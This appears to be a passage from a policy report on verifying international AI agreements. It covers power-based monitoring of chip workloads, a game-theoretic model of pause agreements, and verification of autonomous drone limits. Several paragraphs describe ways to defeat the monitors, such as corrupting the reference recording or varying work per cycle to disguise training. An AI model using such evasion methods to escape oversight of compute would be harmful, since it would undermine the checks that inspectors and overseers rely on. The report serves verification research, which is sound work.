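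At a declared site, inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current drawn by one Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, their software identified with 97 per cent accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI.

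Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitoring method that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded a chip's supply current while it ran only the work its operator had declared, and the monitor raised an alarm when the current looked different from that recording. It detected all 188 scored periods of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

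The operator can defeat this monitor by interfering with the original recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using about 28 minutes of recordings. When he added 90 seconds of training to them, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training and raised no extra alarms. Inspectors who tested it with undisguised training would not have noticed the problem, because the monitor still caught nearly all of that. They would therefore have to control the chip closely while making the recording.

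A single meter on a data centre's power supply reveals less about a model than a sensor on every chip, which might reveal more than the model's owner would accept. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, that training on many chips produces. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise they tried, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, still escaped detection in 13 per cent of day-long runs. In small trials, however, it either nearly doubled or more than tripled the computing power needed to train a model. All the power data came from a simulation, so the method still needs a test in a real data centre.

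*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind the engagement records to a whole data centre. The proposed device would compute digests of all data entering or leaving. An inspector could later pick some of the digests, and the operator would have to produce the original data in a secure facility, where a computer would check it without showing it to the inspector. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Nobody has built the device yet. It would make it hard to send out the results of a secret computation but would not prevent the computation itself, and the design relies on someone watching the building for other connections.

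*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes data centre inspections as "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The draft treaty combines inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, and requires operators to switch off chips that cannot be monitored well enough. For more sensitive sites, it suggests more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Armed forces would probably ask for the same arrangement.

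These methods work much better for the largest general-purpose models than for the small ones that guide drones. A team can train a model to recognise vehicles, or adapt a published one, using a few chips in an ordinary office. The finished model runs on a cheap processor inside the drone. Even at a fully monitored site, a power meter can show that a chip is running a model, but probably not whether the use is military.

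### How growing computing power weakens an agreement

An agreement to pause AI development may become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop improving their best AI models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Two years into the pause, the gap is unchanged, but both countries have 16 times as much computing power. A follower that starts cheating at that point needs only 5.7 months to catch up.

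The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, before paying for monitoring, and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, but only 1 if the rival finds out in time, because both then race. Cheating therefore stops being profitable once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent. As the time for detection shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to maintain that chance:

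| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the value falls below 1, so both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, the latest date the example covers, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. The limit falls to 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart. It rises to 25.5 months if the countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, because this makes the pause more valuable.

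An agreement can't last as long between rivals with similar computing power. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. The limit on an agreement's length also falls to 10.9 months if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. A treaty that restricted new chips as well as new models should therefore last longer.

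Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. When the agreement holds also depends heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. If a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan uses elsewhere in the model, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join the race. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

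A defence ministry would probably be harder to satisfy than the countries in the model. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still escape detection 68 per cent of the time. Gan also counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Including those would make the agreement end sooner. But cheating matters in the model only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, because the original leader still reaches the most advanced AI first once the pause ends. A temporary lead in finding software weaknesses might be worth a lot to an armed force, unlike a lead in drafting memos.

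### Whether AI can be verified

| Mechanism | What is checked, and by whom | What a rival learns | Main way to cheat | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published review rules | Nothing beyond the text | Approval procedures | Secret waivers | Yes, by the US and UK |
| Shared test standards | Nothing, unless observers attend tests | Test methods, perhaps gaps in them | Skip the tests | Among allies |
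| Hotline | The caller's account, by the rival | That a system failed | Call an attack an accident | Yes; the US–Chinese AI channel is new |
| Incidents agreement | Visible movements, by each armed force | Agreed distances and signals | Blame a fault | For crewed ships and aircraft |
| Engagement records | Selected attacks, by a treaty organisation | Details of those attacks; perhaps the number and timing of all | Stage a record or use an unregistered weapon | No, design only |
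| Sampling | A random selection of weapons, by inspectors | Numbers, locations and some technical details | Change the software or hide weapons | For nuclear missiles |
| Chip counting | Production, ownership and location, by inspectors | Size and location of computing sites | Hide smaller sites | Partly, from public sources |
| Workload checks | Type of computation, by sensors or inspectors | When and how heavily a site works | Disguise training or corrupt the reference recording | On single chips and in simulation |

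The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quoted by Altmann, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Fujimoto and Benz explain the problem by comparing AI with missiles. Inspectors under the INF Treaty relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could confirm, but no comparable measurement can show what harm an AI model will do. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

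This is a strong objection to any limit that depends on what a model might do in future, but limits on use often don't depend on that. A drone attack on a forbidden target, such as a nuclear command centre, is evidence of a violation whatever software the drone used, and engagement records would provide some evidence of whether a person chose the target.

Whether a limit on weapons can be verified depends on what the treaty counts. Altmann argues that a ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he did not expect those countries to give them up. A ban that allows remotely controlled drones but forbids autonomous ones would be the hardest to verify, because the same aircraft can be either. Gubrud and Altmann hoped that the large trials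 needed to develop a powerful autonomous weapon would be hard to conceal. That may be true of a new swarm, but a state could test an update to an existing drone largely in simulation.

Limits on developing models are generally easier to verify when development requires more chips. An agreement on the largest training runs could combine factory records, satellite images and power meters, so a violator would have to evade all three. These methods would not reveal a small targeting model trained in an office.

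States also sometimes follow rules that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann give the examples of expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which states have banned without any system for checking compliance. Armed forces gave up little under those bans because other weapons could do the same job. They would give up much more by renouncing autonomous drones if jamming cut operators off from the drones they control, and a state that expected its rival to cheat would have a stronger reason to insist on proof of compliance.
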